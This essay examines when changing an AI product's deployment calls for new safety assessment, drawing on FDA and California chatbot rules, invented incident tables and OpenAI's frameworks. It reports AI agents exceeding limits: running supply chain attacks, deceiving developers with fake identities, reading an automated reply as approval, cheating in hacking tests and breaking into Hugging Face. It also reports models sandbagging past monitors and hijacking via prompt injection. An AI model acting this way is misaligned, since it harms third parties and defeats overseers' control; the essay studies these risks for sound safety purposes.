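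The evidence of harm comes from research, clinical experience and unproven allegations. At the public hearing before the FDA's committee, two university researchers presented evidence that language models can reinforce delusions and give dangerous advice about self-harm. Bethany Russell, who treats and studies children and adolescents, warned of obsessive use and unsafe responses to suicidal users, but also thought AI could expand access to care. Some families have sued. A headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health to Bring AI Into Everyday Medical Conversations* reported that Google and Character.AI were moving towards settling lawsuits over harm to teenagers, though a settlement would not establish whether a chatbot had caused the harm.

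The FDA's committee also discussed offering its hypothetical therapy device to people aged 21 and under. Members expected substantially greater risk than with adults, partly because young people's brains are still developing and their maturity varies widely. They wanted large paediatric trials, continuous supervision by a clinician and a design specific to each age group. They also saw benefits for teenagers who can't go to a therapist because of stigma or their parents' resistance.

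California took a different approach in October 2025 with *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), which regulates companion chatbots. The bill defines these as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Because the definition depends on what the chatbot can do, a general assistant could fall within it even if nobody markets it as a companion. The bill excludes some products, such as bots used only for customer service.

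Operators must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also:

- tell the user that they are interacting with AI;
- remind them at least every three hours, by default, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human;
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

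From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

These duties apply all the time, and none of them requires a new assessment when teenagers start using a product. An earlier version of the bill came closer because, according to an analysis by the California Legislature, it would have required regular independent audits and an annual count of how often chatbots themselves brought up suicide. The enacted law requires neither. Its extra protections also depend on the operator knowing that a user is a minor, which gives an operator little reason to find out. An assessor would do better to ask how many minors are likely to use the system, regardless of any age limit in its terms of service.

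### One model for different users

A company can limit who uses a system instead of making it suitable for everyone. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic restricts access to Mythos. OpenAI limits the strongest cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra to selected testers.

Selecting who can use a system suits cybersecurity because the same skill can protect or harm, depending on who has it. If a model finds a flaw in a hospital's software, the hospital's security team can fix it, but a criminal could use it to steal patients' records. A filter that blocks the criminal's request may also block the security team's, since the two requests can look identical. Selecting the users lets a company relax the filter for people with a good reason to ask. It also lowers two factors in expected harm, the number of uses and the chance that any one of them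 is a harmful attempt.

The two versions still need separate assessments, because a test with the filters on can't show what a selected user could do without them. A test of the restricted version would overstate what most members of the public could do, though it would better indicate the potential damage if the filters failed.

Selecting users is also only as reliable as the company's checks. An approved firm may have a dishonest employee, or someone may steal an employee's password. The list of users tends to grow, too. If a company starts with 50 security teams and adds 20 a month, no single month's additions look important, but after two years there are 530 teams, more than ten times as many as in the original assessment. The company would notice that growth only if it compared the current list with the one it last assessed, as the FDA has device makers do with their products.

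### Rare harms among a billion users

As a product grows, it reaches people whom the early tests didn't include. Suppose one person in 100,000 has a disorder that makes a chatbot's agreement dangerous, because they take it as proof that their delusions are true, and one in 100 of these people gets a reply that seriously harms them. A randomly chosen user then has a 1 in 10 million chance of such harm.

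If the users are independent of one another, the chance of at least one such case among n users is 1 − (1 − p)^n. In a pilot with 10,000 users, that chance is about 0.1 per cent, so the company will almost certainly see nothing wrong. Among a billion users, it can expect about 100 cases, and the chance of having none is effectively zero.

The company would need about 30 million randomly chosen users to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one case, so a bigger pilot is not a practical way to find this problem. But 300 people with the disorder would be enough, provided that the company could supervise them safely. This is a strong reason to decide who might be vulnerable before expanding, instead of waiting for complaints. Similarly, a trial that turns away suicidal patients can't show whether a chatbot is safe for them. The FDA's committee asked for trials that exclude as few people as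 possible.

Even a fairly large trial without any serious harm leaves a lot of uncertainty. If 1,298 people, the number in the Oxford study, used a health chatbot and none came to serious harm, the true rate of such harm could still be as high as about 1 in 430, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Among 230 million people, there could be anywhere from zero to more than half a million cases.

Growth also multiplies the benefits. A chatbot that helps 1,000 people for every person it harms will keep that ratio as it grows from a thousand users to a million, as long as the new users resemble the old ones. Growth alone is therefore a weak reason to withdraw a product, but a much better reason to look for harms that were too rare to matter before.

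Some effects don't grow in proportion to the number of users. In the test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT Health recommended more care than necessary in 83 of 128 responses to non-urgent cases, mostly by suggesting a visit to a doctor. One person with a sore throat who follows this advice loses a morning to an unnecessary visit. If millions of people followed it in the same winter, they could fill the appointments that sicker patients need, including patients who had never used the chatbot.

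## When does a change of deployment matter more than a change of model?

Companies often change a model and its deployment in the same release. A company might replace last year's model and let the new one use a browser, then find that harmful incidents have become more common. It would want to know which change caused the increase, because that affects whether it should spend more on testing new models or new deployments.

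To find out which change mattered more, the company has to compare all four combinations of old or new model and old or new deployment. Figures from before and after the release aren't enough.

### Two hazards, two answers

Suppose the old deployment is a chat assistant that only answers its user, and the new one is an agent that can browse the web and read and send email. The next two tables show harmful incidents per million tasks, and all the figures in them are invented. Data theft by prompt injection might look like this:

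| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Agent | 20 | 5 |

Strangers can rarely get a chat assistant to read their text, so thefts are rare with either model. The new model is better at ignoring planted instructions, which makes little difference in chat but prevents many thefts through an agent, because an agent reads strangers' text constantly.

Moving from chat to the agent adds 19.9 thefts per million tasks with the old model and 4.95 with the new one. The average, 12.425, is the main effect of deployment. Replacing the old model prevents 0.05 thefts per million tasks in chat and 15 in the agent, so the main effect of the model is −7.525. Each main effect is also the average of what that change contributes over the two orders in which the company could make the changes. The two effects add up to 4.9, the whole increase from the old model in chat (0.1) to the new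 model as an agent (5).

An interaction is how much the effect of one change depends on the other. Here the interaction is large, because the new model prevents 14.95 more thefts per million tasks as an agent than in chat.

The company could truthfully announce that the new model leads to a quarter as many thefts as the old one would have in the same agent, but its customers would still suffer 50 times as many thefts as they did with the old chat assistant.

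Now suppose the hazard is harmful expert advice, such as usable instructions for making a poison:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1 | 6 |
| Agent | 1.5 | 12 |

Most of the harm here comes from information the model contains. The new model adds 5 incidents per million tasks in chat and 10.5 in the agent, for a main effect of 7.75. Moving from chat to the agent adds 0.5 with the old model and 6 with the new one, for a main effect of 3.25. This time the interaction increases the harm. Tools add more incidents with the new model, perhaps because it is better at looking up the details it lacks.

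Deployment therefore matters more for data theft and the model matters more for expert advice, even though both examples involve the same models and products. Counting incidents isn't enough to combine these hazards into one answer for the whole product, because that would require judging how serious a poisoning is compared with a stolen address book.

### Predicting the fourth combination

A company that tests only three of the combinations to save money can't reliably calculate the fourth by adding the separate effects of changing the model and the deployment. It probably has results for the old model in both deployments and for the new model in chat. From these it would predict 6.5 cases of harmful advice per million tasks from the new agent (1 + 5 + 0.5), when the true figure is 12. For data theft, it would predict 19.95 instead of 5.

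Multiplying the effects gives better predictions, but they are still wrong. The new model gives harmful advice six times as often in chat, and the agent raises the old model's rate by half, so multiplying predicts a rate of 9. The same method predicts 10 thefts, twice the true figure. The company can avoid these errors only by testing the combination it plans to sell.

The size of each change matters too. Connecting a model to a calendar is a much smaller change than giving it a browser and an inbox, just as a minor model update is much smaller than a new generation. Comparing one particular deployment change with one particular model change therefore can't show that deployment matters more than models in general.

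Rates per task also don't account for growth in use. If the agent is so useful that customers give it ten times as many tasks as they gave the chat assistant, the total number of thefts rises 500-fold instead of 50-fold.

### A comparison with real figures

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, includes a test with the same four-way design. OpenAI had its models do office work in realistic email, messaging, browsing and sales software. The tasks had ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files, but each could be done safely. OpenAI ran each model with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when to stop and get the user's approval, for example before a purchase. It measured how often each model did something unintended, such as leaking data or spending money without permission.

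| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Without confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| With confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |

On average, replacing Sol with Astra lowered the rate by 10.2 percentage points, while adding the policy lowered it by 5.6. The policy prevented many of Sol's mistakes but hardly any of Astra's, so an assessor who knew only how much it had helped Sol would have greatly overestimated its value for Astra.

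The ranking is less clear for unauthorised transactions alone. Sol made them in 38.0 per cent of cases without the policy and 7.4 per cent with it, while Astra's rates were 6.8 and 4.3 per cent. On average, switching from Sol to Astra lowered the rate by about 17.2 percentage points and adding the policy lowered it by about 16.6, so the two effects were practically equal.

OpenAI was testing its own products. It designed the tasks to provoke mistakes, so the rates are much higher than customers should expect. The change in deployment was also small, because all four combinations had access to the software and the deployments differed only in their instructions. A comparison between chat and an agent would probably have shown a larger effect.

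### What favours each side

A deployment change tends to matter more when the old deployment lacked something that the harm requires. An attacker can't steal emails through a model until the model has access to them, however easy it is to trick. A deployment change also tends to matter more when it affects who uses the system, how many people use it or whether anyone checks the results, because a new model may change none of these.

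A change of deployment can matter more than a change of model when the models behave alike. In AISI's tests of hacking skill, all five models sometimes cheated, using shortcuts or actions that the rules prohibited. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. Swapping one of these models for another would at most roughly halve or double the rate of cheating, which is a small change compared with giving an agent internet access.

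A change of model matters more when the existing model lacks the necessary skill. If a model can't find a flaw in a bank's software, permission to attack the bank won't help it much. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, compares Sol and Astra on the same challenges. It reports that the success rate rose from 14 to 63 per cent on the easy challenges, from 17 to 39 per cent on the hard ones, and from 27 to 59 per cent on longer attacks with several stages. Neither model solved any challenges at the highest level.

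AISI found an even sharper difference on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it built without deliberately including a route for an attacker. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control in every run they completed. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, and a mistake in its setup gave the models, including Sol, a better starting position than AISI intended.

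A change of model also matters more than a change of deployment when the deployment is already broad. If a coding agent can already run commands, use the internet and work all night, adding one more tool may make little difference, but a new model will have its own skills and tendencies, which will affect how the agent uses all that access.

### Astra and Sol in the same simulation

The strongest evidence that a change of model can matter more than a change of deployment concerns what models do without being asked. In September 2026, AISI published an evaluation of how OpenAI's models behave when a hacking exercise is going badly. Each model had a difficult task in a simulated network. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the response to each action the tested model took, so it couldn't reach any real system.

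AISI wanted to know whether the agent would attack software outside the exercise. A supply chain attack slips malicious code into software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

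The more than fourfold difference between Astra and Sol came from the model, because the setting was the same. A company that had approved an agent running on Sol with internet access would have made a serious mistake by assuming that Astra could replace Sol without a new assessment.

These percentages depend on a model's skill as well as its willingness to attack. Sol may sometimes have tried and failed. Astra often asked for permission, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval.

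AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such attacks. It considers the main limitation to be that Astra may have detected that it was in a simulation. The result would be much less worrying if Astra attacked only when it correctly identified the targets as fake. But AISI pointed out that in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their limits.

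The same evaluation also provides evidence about changes of deployment. In results that OpenAI published earlier in September, Astra showed this behaviour in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited internet access more explicitly. These counts are comparable with each other but not with the 29.2 per cent figure. The clearer instruction reduced the rate from about 12 per cent to 0.4 per cent, a larger proportional change than the one between Sol and Astra. OpenAI gives no matching figures for Sol, so results aren't available for all four combinations of model and instruction.

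Replacing Sol with Astra had the opposite effect in ordinary programming work. OpenAI took 54,218 past Codex tasks from its own employees and had each model produce the next step in a simulation. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval, 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. Astra showed signs of suspecting a test more often than Sol, but it still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags when OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed such signs.

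The new model was therefore worse in one deployment and better in another. This may be because Astra usually respects limits but is much more capable when it exceeds them, though the tests differ in too many ways to establish this. A company that runs an agent for routine coding could reasonably welcome Astra on this evidence, while one that runs hacking exercises with internet access should be more cautious.

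AISI's accidental attacks on real people in July also differed by model. According to OpenAI, two of the 19 out-of-bounds actions involved Sol, and the others involved another company's models. Nineteen actions are too few to rank the models with confidence, but AISI had given them all the same kind of access, so access alone doesn't explain which models took these actions.

### Is safety a property of the model?

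Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that, with a few exceptions, it makes sense to ask whether a model is safe only in a particular context. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may just mention a deadline and ask the reader to click a link, while the malicious part is the web page behind it. Because the model isn't shown that page, it could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

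Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most of the questions a terrorist would ask about biological weapons are ordinary questions about biology. Similarly, someone spreading disinformation can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories, then add the misleading context himself. In each case, the model lacks the information to tell a harmful request from a harmless one. They conclude that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model, such as email scanners that block harmful links.

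The argument is mainly about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think it applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection, and they accept that some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful however it is used. They still see some value in testing models and training them to refuse. They think testers should use models to learn what attackers will soon be able to do, so that defenders can prepare.

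Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. This view fits the later evidence better than the original claim does. Astra and Sol behaved very differently in the same simulation, and safeguards outside the model, such as an email scanner, don't explain the difference.

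The argument that a model lacks the context to recognize misuse is also weaker for agents. A chat model that writes one email may have no information about the rest of a phishing scheme. An agent that writes the email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords has that information and could refuse. A criminal might split the work among several sessions, but that takes more effort. The more of a task a company lets its agent do, the more the agent's own judgement matters. Safety therefore depends on how the model and the deployment interact, which people tend to overlook when they debate which of the two it belongs to.

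Developers' frameworks for severe risks start with what the model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers testing for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with two thresholds called High and Critical. A model that reaches High in biology, for example, can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whatever its plans for deployment.

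Starting there makes sense because a model with Critical hacking skills could do damage from inside the company, before it has any customers. A rule triggered only by deployment would apply too late. The framework also defines harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. For most models, the main obstacle to harm on that scale is a lack of skill. The framework would be a poor guide to harms such as a stolen inbox or bad medical advice to a teenager, which fall far below its threshold and depend much more on deployment.

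The framework also covers deployment. OpenAI assesses how likely severe harm is "in the context of deployment", taking its safeguards into account. Some of the thresholds also mention tools. One way to reach Critical in cybersecurity is for a "tool-augmented model" to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The same weights might therefore seem to fall short of Critical when tested with poor tools and reach it with good ones.

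### Why not test once, with everything switched on?

The main objection to reassessing deployments is that a developer can make it unnecessary by testing a version of the model that hardly ever refuses before release, with the best available tools and scaffold and plenty of time. Any product the developer sells later will have fewer tools or more safeguards than the tested version, so it should be no more dangerous. Device law treats most narrower uses similarly.

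This would save a lot of work, and it is a sound way to measure capability. But it depends on the test having found the most the model can do. OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on the capabilities that may emerge in real use, since scaffolds and techniques keep improving. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI likewise says its Zero Energy figures show the models' minimum capabilities, even though the models had no safeguards and solved the whole test.

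The limits set in a test can hide much of what a model can do. AISI has found that raising the cap on how much computing an agent may use changes its measured capability, including how difficult a task it can complete. In the harness experiments with Astra, changing what the model could retain greatly raised its score. A later product may therefore exceed the result of a "maximum" test simply because its builders found a better way to use the model.

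Developers may also not try hard enough. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that building the most powerful attack system possible is against a developer's interests, because the developer might have to admit that it is releasing something dangerous and can't prevent the misuse. They recommend that outsiders lead this kind of testing. A model could also deliberately underperform. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this in evaluations, Astra could do so without being caught by monitors designed to detect it. This makes a low score less reassuring, though it doesn't show that Astra underperforms without being told to.

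Even a perfect capability test would not measure safeguards, because testers switch them off to find the most the model can do. Safeguards are specific to a deployment and include who may have an account, which actions the agent needs permission for, which filters run and who sees the alarms. A filter that works on short chats may fail when an agent works all night, and the original test can't show whether it does.

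A product can also have weaknesses outside the model. In July 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, which could operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two security flaws that CAISI found. The testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but when they combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time. It could have let someone take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. Testing the model alone, however thoroughly, would not have found these flaws, because they were in the software around it.

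The objection also becomes weaker as models become more capable. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had so far made it confident that they were safe to deploy with respect to the severe risks it tracked. If a model can't cause severe harm even with everything switched on, the choice of deployment matters little for that risk. But in September 2026 OpenAI found that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The maximum test had therefore shown that the model is dangerous without protection. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* then discusses safeguards against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by the model itself. Whether a product based on Astra is acceptable depends on how well those safeguards work in that product.

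### OpenAI's retest of Astra as an always-on agent

On September 29, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI launched "dots", agents that run continuously on the model. Each has its own cloud computer and browser, follows up on tasks by email, text message and Slack, and can delegate work to other agents. In an appendix to the system card, OpenAI carried over its findings about Astra's capabilities in biology and cybersecurity, but it tested the behaviour and safeguards again in the new product.

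Some of the new tests gave little cause for concern. OpenAI sent the agents 50,000 simulated emails, 16,600 of them attacks, and none of the attacks succeeded. The safeguards blocked about as many dangerous hacking requests as they did in Codex. Someone who favors testing a model only once could fairly say that these tests changed nothing.

In other tests, human testers found weaknesses in how the agents handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation, so OpenAI changed the confirmation policy and retested some of the scenarios. It also gave the agents a series of related tasks in which the limits of their authority kept changing, often without notice. The monitor flagged moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, in 8.6 per cent of samples when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7 per cent when there were ten.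 None of the violations was severe, but adding intermediate tasks more than doubled the rate, even with the same model and harness.

The launch is also a good example of a reassessment that takes less work than a full evaluation. OpenAI concentrated on what was new about the product, which was that the agents work for a long time, take the initiative and read a great deal of other people's text. It didn't repeat all its measurements of Astra's biology knowledge or hacking skill.

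### Where one test is enough

For some purposes, the objection holds. If a small model scores far below a dangerous level when tested with the best tools and no refusals, its developer doesn't need to repeat the test each time it adds a customer or connects the model to a calendar. The margin matters because a model just below the threshold might cross it with a better scaffold. A finding at the top of the scale also carries over to new products. Astra was already at the Critical level in cybersecurity, so no new product could move it higher.

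A finding from the middle of the scale takes more thought to carry over to a new deployment. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology, and OpenAI's definition of Critical includes a model that can make a biological threat without human intervention once it is connected to the right equipment. An always-on agent with a browser and a cloud computer isn't close to that, but an agent running an automated laboratory might be, and its developer would have a strong reason to assess it again.

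The objection is strongest when a developer releases a model's weights publicly. The developer no longer chooses the deployment and usually doesn't know what it is. Users can remove the refusals, connect any tools and train the model further. The developer of a closed model can check the logs for misuse and suspend accounts, but a developer that has released weights can't recall the copies people have already made. A trigger that required the developer to reassess each new deployment would come too late to be of much use.

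The developer therefore has to do its most demanding test before release, assuming that someone will eventually try everything, including further training. AISI studied protein models whose developers had left dangerous data out of training. It found that this safeguard worked well but might not survive fine-tuning, in which someone trains the released model on new data. Testing only the weights as released would miss that risk. Because even a demanding test gives only a lower bound on the model's capabilities, the developer needs a wider safety margin than it would for a model it could still withdraw.

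People who build on released weights control their own deployments. If a hospital uses such a model in a chatbot for patients, it decides what the chatbot can access, who can use it and when a nurse takes over. The hospital can reassess those decisions and switch the chatbot off, even though the model's original developer can do neither.

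## What do AI developers commit to recheck when they change a deployment?

A company that does not release its model's weights can reassess the model whenever it changes the product built on it. Whether it has committed to doing so depends on its safety framework, which describes how it will test for severe risks and guard against them. A framework can require a new assessment when the model changes, when the deployment changes, or when a set time has passed. If deployment changes are not a trigger, the company could connect an existing model to a million email inboxes, and the framework would not require a new test until the next scheduled check.

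OpenAI has published two frameworks and accounts of what it did when its agents misbehaved, so readers can compare its promises with its practice. Its wording is evidence only of what OpenAI has promised, not of what other developers have. In 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its internal reports paralleled Anthropic's and that a Meta framework had partly informed its criteria for which capabilities to track, but companies that write the same kind of report can still update it on different occasions.

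### OpenAI's triggers side by side

The Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) is OpenAI's own policy on the most serious risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets legal requirements, including a California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. When OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May, it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

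The newer framework covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident, compared with thousands of casualties under the older Preparedness Framework. A change of deployment can therefore matter under the newer framework at a much lower level of potential harm.

| Based on | What sets it off | What OpenAI has promised to do | Framework |
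|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally | Test for dangerous capabilities before deployment | Preparedness |
| Model | An agent, even one that only staff use, that substantially extends what AI can do | The same | Preparedness |
| Model | An update or distilled model with an unexpectedly large gain in capability | The same | Preparedness |
| Deployment | A significant change in conditions that makes existing reports "no longer reasonably applicable" | The same | Preparedness |
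| Deployment | Use or integrations that materially increase risk | Assess the risk, then update the model's report as appropriate | Frontier Governance |
| Events | A serious incident | The same | Frontier Governance |
| Events | Reasonable evidence that safeguards aren't working as expected | Review whether they are sufficient | Preparedness |
| Calendar | Six months | Decide whether to update the reports on its most capable models | Frontier Governance |
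| Calendar | Twelve months | Assess the framework itself | Frontier Governance |

A distilled model is a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one. Every trigger for new tests in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also requires that the deployment have a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous level of capability whose risks OpenAI hasn't already addressed in a safeguards report.

### "No longer reasonably applicable"

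OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for a new assessment if a change of deployment undermines either of two reports. The Capabilities Report contains the results of OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities. The Safeguards Report lists the ways a particular deployment could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains.

A new feature can make a Safeguards Report out of date. Suppose OpenAI argues in the report that a model can't carry out an attack by itself because it has no way to act outside the chat window. OpenAI calls this kind of argument "System Architecture" and lists it among the claims that might show a deployment is safe. If the company then gives the model an email account and a cloud computer, the claim is false. Another claim on the list is that the people with access won't misuse the model, which is much harder to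 defend once anyone can sign up. A claim that the model refuses harmful requests would also need retesting once the model has tools, because many models refuse less often when they have them.

New features are less likely to undermine the Capabilities Report, because most won't give the model anything the testers hadn't already given it. A better scaffold could still make the report outdated, and OpenAI promises to watch for such advances and reassess its evaluations as needed.

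OpenAI gives three examples of a significant change in deployment conditions: letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights, and adding significant new features. The first two matter largely because they let other people alter the weights. Only the third clearly covers a product whose weights stay the same. The examples don't include opening a chatbot to teenagers, letting an agent run all night, or switching off a filter. These changes could still count, because the list is only illustrative, but a product manager who checks a planned change against it might conclude that they don't.

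A footnote relaxes the rule for some models with altered weights. If OpenAI has found that a model falls below its High threshold and then fine-tunes, distils or quantises it (stores its weights less precisely so that it is cheaper to run), the company will ordinarily take no additional safety measures unless it has reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. A change of weights is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for new safety work under this framework. The FDA's rule treats physical changes to a device in much the same way.

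How easily a change can undermine a report also depends on how specific the report was. If OpenAI wrote that an agent can't send messages, anyone can see when that stops being true, but almost any later deployment might seem to fit a report that says only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is the framework's standard for safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from ailabwatch, a newsletter on AI companies' safety practices, approved of how widely the framework applies but objected that this standard gives no idea of how much assurance would be enough. If that is right, the vagueness weakens the deployment trigger too, because it is hard to show that a vague report no longer applies.

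A device maker must file with the FDA if a change "could" significantly affect safety or effectiveness, so an engineer who isn't sure what a new feature will do has a reason to file. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also starts from a possibility, the plausible chance of reaching a threshold, but its deployment clause applies only to a change that "makes" the old reports inapplicable, so the engineer would first have to decide that those reports no longer fit.

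If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, makes the final decision. Once an assessment is under way, the group only recommends what to do about the risks, and OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds a commitment to reassess safeguards if new evidence emerges, but leaves the final decision to the leadership. A committee of the board oversees these decisions.

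This arrangement resembles the device rule, in which the manufacturer first decides whether a change needs review. But an FDA investigator can later ask to see the manufacturer's reasoning, while OpenAI brings in outside evaluators if it decides that a deployment warrants them. According to ailabwatch, OpenAI ignored the previous framework's promise of independent audits of the test results. The newsletter considers the new wording weaker but more honest, and doubts that the advisory group or the board would successfully oppose the leadership. That doubt is a prediction, but it points to the main weakness of OpenAI's rule, which is that a team that wants to launch a feature quickly has little reason to describe its own case as doubtful.

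### Changes in use and the six-month check

The Frontier Governance Framework covers changes in how people use a model, which the older clause doesn't mention. Suppose OpenAI learns from its logs that laboratories have started using a general-purpose model to operate their equipment, although OpenAI has added no features and never advertised the model for this. A rule based on intended use could miss this change, as the FDA's can with off-label use. But if the laboratories' use materially increased the risk, it would be one of the framework's stated reasons to update the model's report.

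This promise applies only to models subject to the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI must first have reasonable grounds to believe that a change has "materially undermined" its basis for accepting the risk. It then completes a risk assessment and updates the report as appropriate. But a company often needs some kind of assessment to find those grounds.

Less demanding tests could solve this problem, and OpenAI provides for "lighter-touch" evaluations if it has reason to believe that a model's risk profile may have changed. "May have changed" is a low threshold, much closer to the FDA's "could". But OpenAI writes only that it "may from time to time" run such tests, which doesn't commit it to running any.

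Another passage could be more useful than either. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it documents why, including the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. For the office worker's email assistant, those conditions might include starting to send letters she hasn't read or gaining access to payroll. An engineer planning a new feature could check it against such a list in a few minutes. But the framework doesn't commit OpenAI to doing so before each change.

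Every six months, OpenAI also decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary in any of these cases:

- the model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last update;
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month;
- OpenAI considers the model similarly safe or safer, as the EU code defines this.

The first exemption could cover changes that leave the model's weights unchanged. Suppose a model starts the year as a chat assistant. By July it reads its users' email, works overnight and has five times as many users. Under Stix and colleagues' definition of capability, which assumes ideal conditions, the model's capabilities haven't changed since January, so OpenAI can skip the update. The exemption's wording allows that reading, which would also cost OpenAI less.

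The exemption for a planned release makes sense if the new model will replace the old one. But if customers can keep using the old model for another year, its report may no longer describe the product they are using. OpenAI's duty to respond to increased risk still applies between scheduled checks, so these exemptions matter most when a change has gone unnoticed, which is also when a scheduled check would be most useful.

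The yearly assessment doesn't fill this gap, because it covers the framework, not any particular model. In it, OpenAI considers factors such as new laws, advances in capability and incidents elsewhere in the industry, and decides whether its rules need updating.

### From caution to a break-in

According to its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI has sometimes treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. For example, in July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution.

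This kind of precaution protects against underestimating what a model can do, but not against faults in the product around it, such as the two security flaws that US government testers found in the same agent.

A year later, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nobody was monitoring the model responsible because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company had underestimated what it could do.

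Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards in its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. The agents did the damage in a research environment, where those safeguards were missing. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products were safe, but if it is right, a trigger tied only to product launches would have led to an assessment of the products and not of the research environment.

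OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then examined each kind of work separately before deciding whether to let it resume. This reassessment was based on deployment because it depended on what a run could reach.

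OpenAI's new rules require monitoring for all evaluations and all reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On August 7, when OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, it extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools. To apply these rules, an engineer only has to know which model she is running and whether it has a tool, and doesn't have to judge whether a change is "significant" or a report is still "applicable".

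OpenAI estimates that the monitoring required by the rule adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. If automated monitors flag a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

### Rewriting the Preparedness Framework

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to bring its new safeguards together and better reflect the environments where models operate. OpenAI didn't explain what would happen to the clause on deployment conditions.

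In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and committed to halting further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. On August 18, it still described the update as future work. It kept a significant number of Astra workloads paused but let others continue if they met its new security requirements. Two weeks later, it designated Astra as Critical under the April 2025 thresholds and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. The delays were costly, but the episode shows how much OpenAI can decide case by case when a framework doesn't specify the requirements for its highest level.

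The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI guidelines from September 29 cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment.

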